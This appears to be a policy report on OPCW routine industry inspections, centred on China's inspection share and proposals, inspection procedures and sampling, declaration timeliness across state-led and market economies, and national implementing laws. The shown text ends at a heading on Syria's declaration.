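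China also receives a small share of the world's inspections for the size of its industry. It received 27 of the 241 industry inspections in 2015 and 28 in 2016, or 11% to 12% each year, while it had about a quarter of all declared facilities.

Those 28 visits were concentrated in three coastal provinces. Jiangsu received nine, Zhejiang five and Shandong four, almost two-thirds of the total. Seven other provinces and municipalities shared the remaining ten. The other 21 provincial-level regions of mainland China had no OPCW industry inspection that year, although some may have had few plants to inspect. Any check on a company's declaration in those regions that year had to come from Chinese officials.

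China's inspections became less frequent during the pandemic. China reports 75 industry inspections from 2018 to the end of 2022, an average of 15 a year. It says it made exceptions to help the Secretariat catch up, such as opening five temporary points of entry, admitting teams during public holidays and letting one mission cover Schedule 2 plants in different provinces.

The OPCW now often saves travel by having a team inspect more than one site on the same trip. In 2024 it ran 54 of these sequential missions, 42 of them within a single country. Such trips suit a large country with clusters of chemical plants, but they do not raise the limit on its inspections, so five sites visited on one trip still count as five of China's 20.

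### Who should receive the next inspection?

In its position paper, China asks for two changes in how the Secretariat distributes inspections. The first concerns Schedule 2 plants that make chemicals now common in civilian industry, above all the group used in newer flame retardants. China says these plants have contributed to a backlog of inspections, and it wants the Secretariat to review how it assesses their risk and to reinspect them less often where the risk is low.

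There is a reasonable case for shifting some inspections from Schedule 2 plants to OCPFs. A Schedule 2 inspection takes 18 inspector days on average, and an OCPF inspection takes just over eight. Ten fewer Schedule 2 inspections would free enough time for about 21 OCPF inspections, and many OCPFs have never been inspected. Returning to a plant that has made the same flame retardant for ten years and passed several inspections may be a poor use of inspectors' time.

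On the other hand, these chemicals are on Schedule 2 because they are related to nerve agents, and a larger civilian market doesn't change their chemistry. The proposal would also reduce the number of inspections in China. If China is already receiving its 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections, the OPCW would have to use the time it saved on Schedule 2 inspections to inspect plants in other countries.

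The second change concerns OCPFs. Sites that have already been inspected are less likely to be drawn, so countries with few plants are selected less and less often as inspectors visit more of those plants. According to China, the Secretariat expected in 2023 that a "tipping point" would come within five to eight years, when the number of states with uninspected OCPFs would have fallen from 50 to 30. If all 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 had gone to uninspected sites, 50 countries would have received an average of fewer than three each. With 30 countries, the average would have been between four and five.

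China proposes that the Secretariat treat a site as uninspected again after a certain number of years. Countries whose plants all had their first inspection long ago would then return to the main pool. In support, China cites a 2011 guideline from the OPCW's Executive Council that no state party should go more than about eight years between industry inspections. But that guideline applies to countries, so an inspection at any one site satisfies it. For the 80 states with inspectable facilities, it requires only about ten inspections a year in total.

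China also relies on the wording about equitable geographical distribution, which it calls the primary factor in choosing OCPFs. Part IX lists it first but does not rank the factors. "Equitable" could equally mean that every plant should have a similar chance of a visit, whichever country it is in, and in that case China should receive more inspections. China has about 29% of the sites in the two lower categories, so its proportional share of the 147 visits in 2024 would have been 42, more than twice the ceiling.

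Still, China's proposal has merit apart from China's own interest in it. A manager who knows that inspectors hardly ever return after the first visit has little reason to expect another check, even if the plant changes completely. Putting old sites back in the pool would restore some uncertainty about whether inspectors will return. But each return visit would take the place of a first visit somewhere else, which is a serious drawback when thousands of sites are still waiting.

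China's partial answer is to concentrate return visits on sites where the first inspection left doubts or raised issues, or where output or the number of plants has changed significantly. This would use inspectors better than returning to old sites at random. For OCPFs, though, the Secretariat would have to rely on declarations that give production only as a broad range, so it would miss many changes. States discussed Schedule 2 risk assessment and the performance of the OCPF selection method in informal consultations in 2024.

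### How many inspections will states pay for?

All of these proposals divide up a total that is smaller than it was before the pandemic.

| Year | Industry inspections |
|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 241 each year |
| 2020 | 82 |
| 2021 | 80 |
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 |
| 2026 (planned) | 210 |
| 2027 (planned) | 241 |

Inspectors made 718 visits from 2020 to 2024. At the old rate they would have made 1,205, so the shortfall equals about two years of visits at that rate.

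India has pressed for a return to 241 inspections. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council in October 2025, its delegation regretted the plan for 210 and argued that the OPCW could afford 241 without increasing its budget. The following month, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India called 241 a restoration of the earlier level and suggested covering any funding gap in 2027 with money left over from 2024, including late contributions.

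India had 680 declared facilities in 2023, and almost certainly more than 340 of them are Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, so its ceiling is also 20. If India and China already receive their maximum, any additional inspections in these categories would go to other states. To give China more than 20 inspections, states would have to amend the Verification Annex.

In November 2025, the OPCW (2025) adopted a budget that set the number of industry inspections at 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It allotted €33.2 million to verification in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027, although these sums also pay for work on chemical weapons. Verification spending therefore rises by less than €1 million, while inspections rise by 31. The 2027 funding was provisional, and states were to review the organisation's finances again in 2026.

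The Executive Council kept the higher number of inspections in the draft 2027 budget. *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the organisation's papers, dates the Council's decision to 7 October 2026. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain described the Council's support as unanimous and welcomed the return to 241 inspections. The Conference gives final approval, and its agenda for 23 November 2026 included the revised budget, according to TASS.

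By then the OPCW was short of cash. Its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that member states had not paid about €20 million of their 2026 contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The United States is the largest contributor. Greg Koblentz, an American specialist on biological and chemical weapons, said it had paid only 20% of its €17 million by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If so, the United States owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve.

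Dallafior asked all divisions of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while they revised their plans for 2027, so the OPCW may not complete the 210 inspections planned for 2026. She also warned that the OPCW would have to suspend its planned operations from 1 January unless it was paid promptly, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The return to 241 inspections in 2027 therefore depends on the missing contributions arriving.

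## What do inspectors get to see at a plant?

Inspectors have at most 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF, and government officials may stay with them throughout. That is usually enough time to check the plant's declaration and to look for signs of weapons work in the buildings they enter. But inspectors need the host's consent for some other activities at these sites, such as examining records.

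### From the notice to the final report

If the Secretariat selects the imaginary works with three plants for a Schedule 3 inspection in 2026 and notifies the National Authority on a Thursday morning, the inspectors can reach the gate on Tuesday morning at the earliest.

The National Authority has one hour to acknowledge an inspection notice, which names the inspectors. Under Part II of the Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it cannot then remove any of them from the team. But a state can reject proposed inspectors in advance without giving a reason. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, and the objection takes effect after 30 days.

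An inspection team usually has two to four members. According to the UK government, British officials meet the team at the airport and open its mandate, which contains the Director-General's instructions for the visit. The officials check the inspectors' passports and compare their equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, with the OPCW's approved list. The host then has 12 hours to bring the team to the plant. In Britain, the escort is usually two civil servants and an adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

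At the plant, managers brief the team for up to three hours on the layout, the products and the basis of the declaration. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention includes access restrictions and confidentiality rules in the briefing, so a company can explain what it wants to protect before the team enters a production building. The inspectors then propose which areas to visit and in what order, and the two sides agree on a plan.

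On their walk through the site, inspectors typically ask to see places that have little to do with production, such as the waste treatment area, warehouses, laboratories, disused plants, the fire station and the first-aid room. A factory that secretly made a nerve agent would have to protect its workers, which is probably why inspectors ask about air filters, vapour detectors and the medicines in stock. They also count the corrosion-resistant reactors. Ordinary manufacturers have good reasons to own any one of these things, but several together would be hard to explain at a plant that declares only mild products.

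Inspectors may not operate any equipment themselves, and must ask the staff to carry out any operation they want to see.

Next they check the paperwork. For a Schedule 3 chemical, they try to account for every tonne. Suppose the works began 2025 with 12 tonnes in stock and made 150 tonnes, for a total of 162. If it sold 140 tonnes, lost 4 as waste and ended the year with 18 in stock, the figures balance. If the stock records showed only 3 tonnes left instead of 18, 15 tonnes would be missing, and the inspectors would ask where they went. For the two OCPF plants, they only need to confirm the total output, because the state has not declared the individual chemicals.

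Inspectors can interview any employee, but only with representatives of the host state present. A foreman who knew about an undeclared production line would have to reveal it in front of his own government's officials. These officials can object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors submit the question to the state in writing, and they can note a refusal in their report.

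The team writes up its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The company and the National Authority read a draft, point out errors and ask for changes where it contains sensitive business information. In Britain, officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. Back in The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with supervisors and may revise the report. The final version usually follows within two weeks. American companies have at least seven working days to comment on it, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

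### Stronger rights at Schedule 2 sites

Part VII of the Verification Annex governs inspections of Schedule 2 sites, Part VIII those of Schedule 3 sites and Part IX those of OCPFs.

| Rule | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
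| Facility agreement | Yes, unless both sides consider it unnecessary | Only if the host state asks | Only if the host state asks |
| Access to the declared plants | Main focus of the inspection | Main focus of the inspection | Main focus, but the host may manage access |
| Access to the rest of the site | Under the facility agreement or managed access | As far as both sides agree | As far as both sides agree |
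| Access to records | The host must provide it "as appropriate" | If both sides agree that it would help | If both sides agree that it would help |
| Sampling | Required | Optional | Optional |

Part II gives inspectors a right to "unimpeded access", but only under these more specific rules. A host could therefore refuse to show sales records at an OCPF without obviously breaking the treaty. In practice, though, the UK government tells companies at every type of site to have production records, invoices and delivery notes ready. A host that withholds records also risks a finding that the inspectors could not verify the declaration, so it has a strong reason to provide them.

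Hosts get the longest notice, five days, at the plants the OPCW knows least about. In that time, workers could probably drain and rinse a reactor and remove incriminating papers. They would find it harder to remove a special ventilation system or invent a year of consistent purchase, production and sales records. States nevertheless discussed an "increase in notification days" in 2024, according to the OPCW.

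A facility agreement is a contract between the state and the OPCW that sets out how inspectors will work at one site. For a Schedule 2 site, the two sides should conclude it within 90 days of the first inspection. It covers how often and how thoroughly inspectors will check the site, and the detailed procedures they will follow. The US government has a model agreement that leaves a blank for the maximum size of the team, makes English the working language and gives the Convention priority if the two texts conflict. Settling these points in advance leaves more of the 96 hours for the inspection.

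### How a company protects a trade secret

Managed access lets a company hide information unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it shows the inspectors enough to judge compliance. Suppose one of the OCPF plants at the imaginary works uses a new catalyst that competitors would like to identify. The catalyst's name appears on the control-room screen and in all 60 batch records from the past year.

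The manager covers the screen before the inspectors come in. For the 60 batch records, the company offers what the UK government calls "random selective access". The inspectors choose any six, so the company cannot prepare six clean ones in advance. The manager blacks out the catalyst's name before handing over the chosen records, but the inspectors can still read what the plant made, how much and when.

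The method protects the secret well, but it can easily miss evidence. If three of the 60 records contained evidence of an undeclared chemical, six records chosen at random would include at least one of the three only 28% of the time. With 15 records, the chance would rise to 59%. Letting inspectors see more records is a good way for a company to answer a suspicion, because it makes them more likely to find any evidence that exists.

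The UK government advises companies to use managed access measures sparingly, because inspectors may become suspicious of a site that uses them routinely and ask for more information. A company that uses them must still show that its activities comply with the Convention.

Other measures protect sensitive information after the inspectors have seen it. The inspectors lock and seal their workroom whenever they leave it. The company helps decide how the OPCW classifies the report, and only OPCW staff who need to see commercially sensitive information may do so. In Britain, it is a crime to disclose information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act without authorisation, with narrow exceptions.

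### What the results for 2024 mean

The OPCW sorts problems by seriousness, and a single inspection can produce more than one kind.

| Result | Meaning | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to add information | Minor errors, such as a wrong address, product code or number of plants | 108 of 200 |
| Issue requiring further attention | A larger error or omission, such as an undeclared plant on the site or a badly wrong production figure | 11 of 200 |
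| Uncertainty | The inspectors could not verify the declaration or rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, because they lacked records or access | 0 of 200 |
| Site not open to inspection | The site did not qualify, but errors in its declaration suggested that it did | 3 of 137 at OCPFs |

Issues requiring further attention usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. If all 11 of the issues in 2024 arose there, they affected about one in five of the 52 inspections at those sites. That would be a fairly high rate for errors serious enough that the state has to correct and resubmit its declaration.

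An uncertainty would be more damaging because, according to the UK government, it suggests to every other state that the host is violating the Convention. Companies and National Authorities therefore have a strong incentive to find a missing invoice or unlock a door before the team leaves. Inspectors may also hesitate to record an uncertainty, so having none on record does not show that every inspection went smoothly.

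After a clean result, other states know that the plant's records were consistent, that its buildings matched its declaration and that the inspectors saw no sign of Schedule 1 production. They do not know what happened in parts of the site the team did not visit, or what the plant will make after the team leaves. Inspectors return to a Schedule 2 site every few years, so the result may stay useful until the next visit, but the result for an OCPF may be decades old before anyone checks again.

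Most of these results also rest on documents the company itself produced. Chemical samples provide physical evidence, but inspectors took them in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024. The number had already fallen from 11 in 2015 to six in 2019, before the pandemic, and inspectors took no samples in 2021 or 2022. Under Part VII, sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites, but inspectors took no samples at at least 36 of the 42 such sites they visited in 2024.

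Cost is part of the reason, since sampling usually adds two inspectors to the team, and they need about 20 square metres of laboratory space with power and water. Site staff take the samples while the inspectors and officials watch, and the team normally analyses them on site. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, sending a sample to an outside laboratory requires the host's consent.

Regular sampling in Syria led inspectors to a chemical that they could easily have missed in a routine inspection without sampling. Under a special decision, inspectors are to visit a Syrian military research centre twice a year, take samples and enter every room. In 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the centre's sites, and six years later the Syrian authorities had still not explained it to the OPCW's satisfaction.

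### Access in China

The Chinese government maintains that every inspection in China has confirmed the country's compliance. According to the Foreign Ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), inspection teams "have spoken highly of China's efforts". Outsiders cannot check these claims against the inspection reports, which are confidential. It is unclear whether former inspectors would describe their access to Chinese plants as favourably.

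The OPCW's worldwide figures offer a limited independent check. China's total number of industry inspections rose from 475 in April 2023 to 508 at the end of 2024, so inspectors almost certainly visited Chinese plants in 2024. The OPCW recorded no uncertainties worldwide that year, so no team in China formally reported that missing records or a lack of access had stopped it from verifying a declaration. The figures don't show whether this was also true in earlier years, and some of the 11 issues requiring further attention may have arisen in China.

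Many of China's examples of cooperation concern travel. Every state must choose points of entry from which inspectors can reach any site within 12 hours. China opened five temporary points of entry during the pandemic. These, along with trips across provinces and inspections over two consecutive weeks, saved the Secretariat time and money but gave inspectors no additional rights inside a plant.

The pandemic also interrupted access to most kinds of plant. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it reached a temporary arrangement with the Secretariat in early 2022 and received 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection that year. It lists none at Schedule 3 sites or OCPFs. Giving priority to the more dangerous chemicals was sensible, but China's largest categories of plant apparently had no inspections that year. The ministry says that inspections in every category returned to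 their earlier level at the start of 2023.

Both central and local officials took part in these visits in 2015, according to the government's annual report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. This is normal, and British officials also accompany inspectors. At a private plant, though, an escort who discovers that the company has hidden something from the government has a reason to pursue it. At a state-owned plant, the escort also represents the owner, so workers have even less reason to contradict the declaration.

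The little evidence available does not suggest that China received special treatment on sampling. In 2015, inspectors took samples in one of China's 27 industry inspections (4%) and in 10 of the 214 elsewhere (5%), though with only one Chinese case, the similarity could be a coincidence. China wants sampling to concentrate on the riskier Schedule 2 plants because the equipment and reagents are expensive to transport. That would be a reasonable use of a handful of sampling inspections, but inspectors would then rarely take samples at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, in China or elsewhere.

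### Who decides how serious an error is?

China also wants the Secretariat to reduce "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion" when it evaluates inspection results. China cites no case in which inspectors treated a Chinese plant unfairly, but the procedure leaves room for judgement. In the report template that the UK government provides for companies, inspectors list unresolved problems as "pending issues". The team leader may say how serious they seem, but the Secretariat decides each issue's category only when it prepares the final report. A National Authority can therefore sign the preliminary findings without knowing whether it faces a simple correction or an uncertainty.

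The definitions are also loose. "Considerably inaccurate" production figures can lead to an issue requiring further attention, but one inspector might take the phrase to mean an error of 10% and another an error of 50%. Clearer criteria would help states with no connection to China and make the OPCW's yearly totals easier to compare.

Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. If only errors above 20% counted as serious, a company could understate its output by 15% every year and expect nothing worse than a request for a correction. An experienced inspector may also find a combination of small oddities at one plant suspicious, even if none crosses a numerical limit. The Secretariat could publish clearer criteria for ordinary errors and still let inspectors explain why an unusual combination worries them.

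### Is China cooperative, or is the test easy?

China's inspections have gone smoothly, perhaps because the Chinese authorities cooperated well, or perhaps because inspections require so little of a host that cooperating is easy. Both explanations probably apply, to degrees that differ between categories of plant.

The case that cooperation is real is stronger at Schedule 2 sites, where the host gets only two days' notice, the visit can last four days, and inspectors check three years of records. China accepted 14 such inspections in 2022, when strict pandemic rules made it unusually hard to receive foreign visitors.

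At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the ease of the inspections probably explains more of the host's cooperation. The host has five days to prepare, and the inspectors stay for a day at most. They normally check records only for the previous year and the current year to date, and they rarely take samples. An operator that only makes paint ingredients has little to fear from such a visit, and its government has little reason to obstruct it. China may have accepted more than 500 industry inspections partly because they are so undemanding.

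The results from other countries support this reading. In 2024 no industry inspection in any country ended in an uncertainty, although the countries with inspectable plants have very different governments and attitudes to outside scrutiny. They may all have cooperated fully, but because every country passed, a pass is weak evidence of how willing any one of them is to open its plants.

China could provide better evidence itself. Its National Authority should have a copy of the final report on every inspection. The UK government's report template has a section on how well the host cooperated, where inspectors can record refused interviews and unanswered questions. China could ask the OPCW to let it publish that section of each report, with any trade secrets removed.

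## How do other state-led economies compare with market economies?

State-led economies declare their chemical plants about as punctually as other countries do. One of the worst delays was by the United States, which gave the OPCW no declaration of its private industry for about three years after the Convention took effect. Public records can't show whether governments leave state-owned plants out of their declarations more often than private ones, but they suggest that a country's laws matter more than who owns its factories.

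### Who files on time?

The dates in this table are when the OPCW received each country's annual OCPF update. They come from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025) and from the lists the OPCW published a year later, which give no exact dates for 2026.

| Country | Due 30 March 2024 | Due 31 March 2025 | Due 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 28 March | 21 March | On time |
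| Russia | 19 March | 11 March | On time |
| India | 26 February | 28 March | On time |
| Saudi Arabia | 20 March | 20 February | On time |
| Iran | 15 March | 5 March | Missing at deadline |
| Viet Nam | 16 April | 29 April | Missing at deadline |
| Belgium | 27 March | 1 April | On time |
| Denmark | 15 April | 16 April | Missing at deadline |
| Ireland | 1 May | 2 April | Missing at deadline |
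| Singapore | 5 April | 4 April | Missing at deadline |
| United Kingdom | 19 March | 18 March | On time |
| United States | 29 March | 28 March | On time |

China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Viet Nam together met eight of their ten filing deadlines (80%) in 2024 and 2025. The other states with something to declare met 129 of 168 (77%). Five countries are too few to show a small difference, since one more late filing would have lowered their rate to 70%. But if state ownership made governments much worse at filing on time, the effect should appear in these figures.

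Viet Nam's record looks most like Denmark's. Both missed all three deadlines, but in the first two years they filed within a month after the due date. Denmark warned the OPCW in 2025 that it expected difficulties, and Ireland and Singapore did so in 2026.

Filing on time is weak evidence that a list is complete, since leaving out a plant does not make a declaration late. An office can meet the deadline by resubmitting last year's list with a few changes, while a more careful office may file a week late because it waits for answers from companies whose status is unclear.

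### Russia and India

The OPCW's tables also show which categories of plant each country declares. The entries below are for activities in 2024.

| Country | Schedule 1 facilities | Schedule 2 sites | Schedule 3 sites | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Viet Nam | No | No | No | Yes |
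| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Russia's National Authority is the Ministry of Industry and Trade. Private companies such as EuroChem and PhosAgro make much of the country's fertiliser, while the state controls Gazprom and Rosneft, which own large refineries and gas-processing plants. The state probably owns a smaller share of Russia's declared plants than of its oil, gas and chemical industry as a whole, because sites that make only hydrocarbons are exempt from declaration.

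Several governments accuse Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme, but there is little public evidence about its civilian plants. In 2024, no industry inspection ended in an uncertainty in Russia, India, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Viet Nam or any other country, so the results for that year don't show a difference between state-led and market economies.

Russia is also in a formal dispute at the OPCW. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used a procedure in Article IX of the Convention that lets states ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another state. Russia replied on 13 March, and France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). The notice does not identify the subject. The exchange is evidence of bad relations, but not of a problem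 at a chemical plant.

India has a mixed economy, with large public companies such as Indian Oil alongside thousands of private firms. Its National Authority collects declarations and is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. It is therefore not in a ministry responsible for promoting the chemical industry.

India ratified the Convention in 1996, but its *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* did not take effect until July 2005, and even then two sections were not yet in force. Officials therefore had no dedicated law to make companies report during the Convention's first eight years. The Act lets the National Authority demand information from anyone, and companies may not knowingly give false answers. The Authority can also order a firm to close, or have its electricity and water cut off. These orders bind public authorities as well as private persons.

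The number of facilities India declared rose sharply between 2007 and 2009, within a few years of the Act taking effect, so officials may have used their new powers to find plants that had never reported. If the law was the main reason for the rise, India's earlier omissions resulted from weak legal authority, since ownership of the industry had not changed comparably.

The Act also lets the central government refuse an inspection of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" on grounds of national security or economic interest. The Act does not define this term, so it has the same meaning as in the Convention, which is a facility designed or used to make weapons. The clause should therefore not allow India to turn inspectors away from an ordinary dye or pesticide plant.

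### Iran, Saudi Arabia and Viet Nam

Ownership is hard to classify in Iran. The state's National Petrochemical Company once ran most of the country's petrochemical plants but has since sold many to holding companies whose shareholders include public pension funds. A plant may therefore be legally private even though its managers depend on the government.

Iran declares all four categories of plant. The OPCW's tables show that Iran filed for Schedule 2 sites for both 2023 and 2024, but they list no date for its national totals of Schedule 2 chemicals in either year. This gap may have an innocent explanation, because the three-year rule for Schedule 2 sites also covers plants that have since stopped.

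Iran missed the 2026 deadline, which fell in the middle of a war. Its ambassador to the OPCW told the Executive Council that the United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February (*Statement by Ambassador Hadi Farajvand*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, dates the conflict from February to April.

The war is the obvious explanation for Iran's missing declaration, though neither Iran nor the OPCW has publicly given a reason. Ukraine has met all three deadlines since 2024 despite being at war with Russia. But the United Arab Emirates also missed the 2026 deadline, after filing on time in the previous two years. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar met it.

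It is also unclear whether Iran filed soon afterwards. On 21 April the OPCW (2026) put the number of declarations received for 2025 at 72, the same as at the deadline. If that figure was up to date, Iran had still not filed three weeks after the deadline. But the OPCW may have repeated its count from the deadline, since 11 countries filed in the same three weeks of 2025 and it would be surprising if none did in 2026.

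The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Sixty-Seventh Meeting* (2025) describes reported attacks on the Shahid Meysami Group in Karaj, west of Tehran, during an earlier round of fighting in June 2025. A declared chemical site and a laboratory that the OPCW had approved for analysing samples were in the immediate vicinity. Secretariat staff checked public information for signs of possible damage.

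Iran's delegation to the OPCW (2025) asked the Executive Council to condemn the June attacks on the country's chemical and petrochemical industry, and named the South Pars gas field and several refineries among the targets. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further and claimed that Israel had attacked sites under OPCW verification. Iran still submitted its plans for 2026 on time that autumn, so the attacks did not stop its declarations office from working.

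Saudi Arabia declares Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, owns 70% of SABIC, the country's largest chemical company. But foreign companies also own parts of the industry. The American firm Dow, for example, is Aramco's partner in the Sadara complex at Jubail. A foreign partner with its own engineers on site would make it harder for a government to hide a production line, so a government that owns shares in a plant does not always control everything outsiders can learn about it.

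Viet Nam's Ministry of Industry and Trade handles its declarations. The state owns Vinachem, a large chemical group, but foreign and private manufacturers also have plants in the country. Viet Nam declares only OCPFs and national trade totals, which should be much less work than the declarations of China or India, so the size of its declaration can't explain its repeated delays. They may come from staff shortages, slow replies from companies or slow approvals, but the OPCW's records do not show which.

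There is no published dispute over a routine industry inspection in Saudi Arabia or Viet Nam. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government can settle most problems with the Secretariat in private.

### Three years without American industry

The US Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Member states had 30 days to submit their first declarations. The US government declared its own weapons and related facilities, but it had no law requiring private companies to report their production, even though the main chemical industry association supported the treaty.

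Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. The Commerce Department then had to write detailed rules, which it published at the end of December 1999. The United States submitted its industry declaration to the OPCW in the spring of 2000, about three years late, and inspections of American industrial plants began soon afterwards.

Inspectors carried out nine inspections at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites in the United Kingdom in 1998 and 1999, according to the UK government. British companies accepted these inspections while their American competitors faced none. The United States had experienced officials and a large budget, so its delay in declaring private industrial sites shows that even a rich country can't do this without the necessary law.

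The 1998 Act also lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. The Convention allows no such refusal for routine inspections, so using this power against one would break the treaty even though it would be legal under US law. No president is known to have used it to keep inspectors out of a commercial chemical plant. But other governments can point to it if they want similar powers, and India passed its narrower clause two years later.

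A second limit is that inspectors may take samples, but no sample may leave the United States for analysis. This changes little at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, where the host can already refuse to send samples to an outside laboratory. It matters more at Schedule 2 sites and would matter most in a challenge inspection. If on-site tests were inconclusive, the OPCW would have to rely on a US laboratory, and other states would have to trust a result produced in the country under suspicion.

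Private ownership can add another step, because officials need a warrant from a judge if an American company does not consent to an inspection. In a state-led economy, the government can order a state-owned plant to admit inspectors. State ownership may therefore make access easier, even if it also makes it easier to hide something before inspectors arrive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, collects declarations from American companies. Its *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page describes a simple way to prevent wasted inspections. Suppose an American OCPF made 300 tonnes of unlisted chemicals in 2025 but will make only 150 tonnes in 2026. Until the United States files its 2026 figures at the end of March 2027, the OPCW will still list the site as open to inspection. If the company tells BIS by 14 December 2026 that it will fall below 200 tonnes,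 it can avoid a possible visit in the first three months of 2027. Similar early updates could prevent wasted trips to other countries too.

### What Britain publishes

Britain's annual report to Parliament for 2025 gives, for each category, the number of organisations that have declared activities since 1997 and the number of inspections. These figures show changes that a single total would hide. The number of organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, while the number declaring Schedule 3 production fell from 14 to none. China has published similar totals only for some years.

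Britain also collects data from companies that handle Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in amounts below the Convention's thresholds, so officials know many of the firms that could cross a threshold if they grew. In 2025, 253 organisations reported in this way. The number had risen from 193 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, probably because reporting practice changed or officials found firms they had previously missed, rather than because the industry grew that fast. Even an experienced authority in a market economy may therefore have gaps in its list.

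Inspectors visited British OCPFs 16 times from 2021 to 2025, a rate of about one inspection per declaring organisation every 22 years. The rate in China in 2015 and 2016 was one inspection per site every 110 years. The rates are not exactly comparable, because an organisation can own several sites, but most of the gap comes from the ceiling on inspections in China.

In 2025 inspectors took samples at one British OCPF, as they had the year before. Sampling at such sites is optional, so it is firmer evidence of cooperation than general praise from either side. The UK government also reports that every inspected site provided "first-class co-operation" and that no issues remained unresolved. Outsiders can't check these claims, or the Chinese government's similar ones, against the inspection reports.

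Britain does not publish how many inspections led to a request to correct a declaration. Publishing that number would not expose any company's secrets, and Parliament could judge the quality of declarations better from it than from whether they arrived on time.

### Ownership, capacity or rivalry?

The differences between these countries have at least three possible causes. State ownership might tempt governments to hide plants, some authorities might lack the laws or staff to do the work, and political rivals might accuse each other more often.

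Administrative capacity, especially legal powers, is the best-supported explanation. In the United States, companies began to report only after Congress passed a law and the Commerce Department wrote rules under it. India's count rose after its own law took effect. Ownership of industry had not changed on a large scale in either country, so it probably doesn't explain either case.

Many other countries still have gaps in their laws. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 states parties had legislation covering all the basic measures, 36 had partial legislation, and 27 had either passed none or not reported any to the OPCW. These figures come from the states themselves. Some governments reported less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributed partly to poor record-keeping. Some also reported high staff turnover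 and shortages of staff and technical expertise.

How much money and staff a government has explains less. Denmark, Ireland and Singapore are rich countries with effective governments, and each missed all three deadlines. Their officials may not have thought a delay of a few days or weeks mattered.

Rivalry between governments affects which problems become public. In late 2025 the United States objected to Iran's place on the OPCW's Executive Council. Iran replied in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that regional groups choose the council's members and that the Asian group had chosen Iran unanimously. In 2018 the American ambassador had accused Iran of an incomplete declaration, but that accusation concerned old weapons rather than factories, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). A count of such accusations would reflect hostility between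 governments at least as much as how well they declare their plants.

Russia and Iran can't be used to separate the effect of state ownership from that of rivalry, because both have large state sectors and both oppose the Western governments that accuse them. Saudi Arabia is a more useful case because its state owns much of its industry but it has good relations with Washington. It has no comparable public dispute over its declarations, which fits the view that rivalry produces most of the accusations. However, the absence of a dispute could also be because Saudi Arabia declares no Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 plants, which gives other states less to worry about.

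The effect of ownership on the completeness of declarations is therefore still unknown. It would be easier to measure at plants that have changed owners under the same National Authority. In 2023, for example, Russian courts transferred Metafrax, a large methanol producer, from private owners to the state. If declarations became less complete at several such plants after the state took over, but not at similar private plants, ownership would be a likely cause. The Secretariat should have the declarations needed for this comparison, but they are confidential.

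## What have declarations and routine inspections missed?

A country can file its industrial declarations on time, pass its routine inspections and still have chemical weapons. Routine inspectors visit only sites that the government has declared, so they would miss a secret laboratory. Syria is the best-documented case. The OPCW doubted its declaration for more than ten years, and in May 2026 found dozens of munitions that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared. Western governments also accuse Russia of keeping an undeclared programme, and the United States has raised doubts about China and Iran, with less public evidence.

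### Syria's declaration

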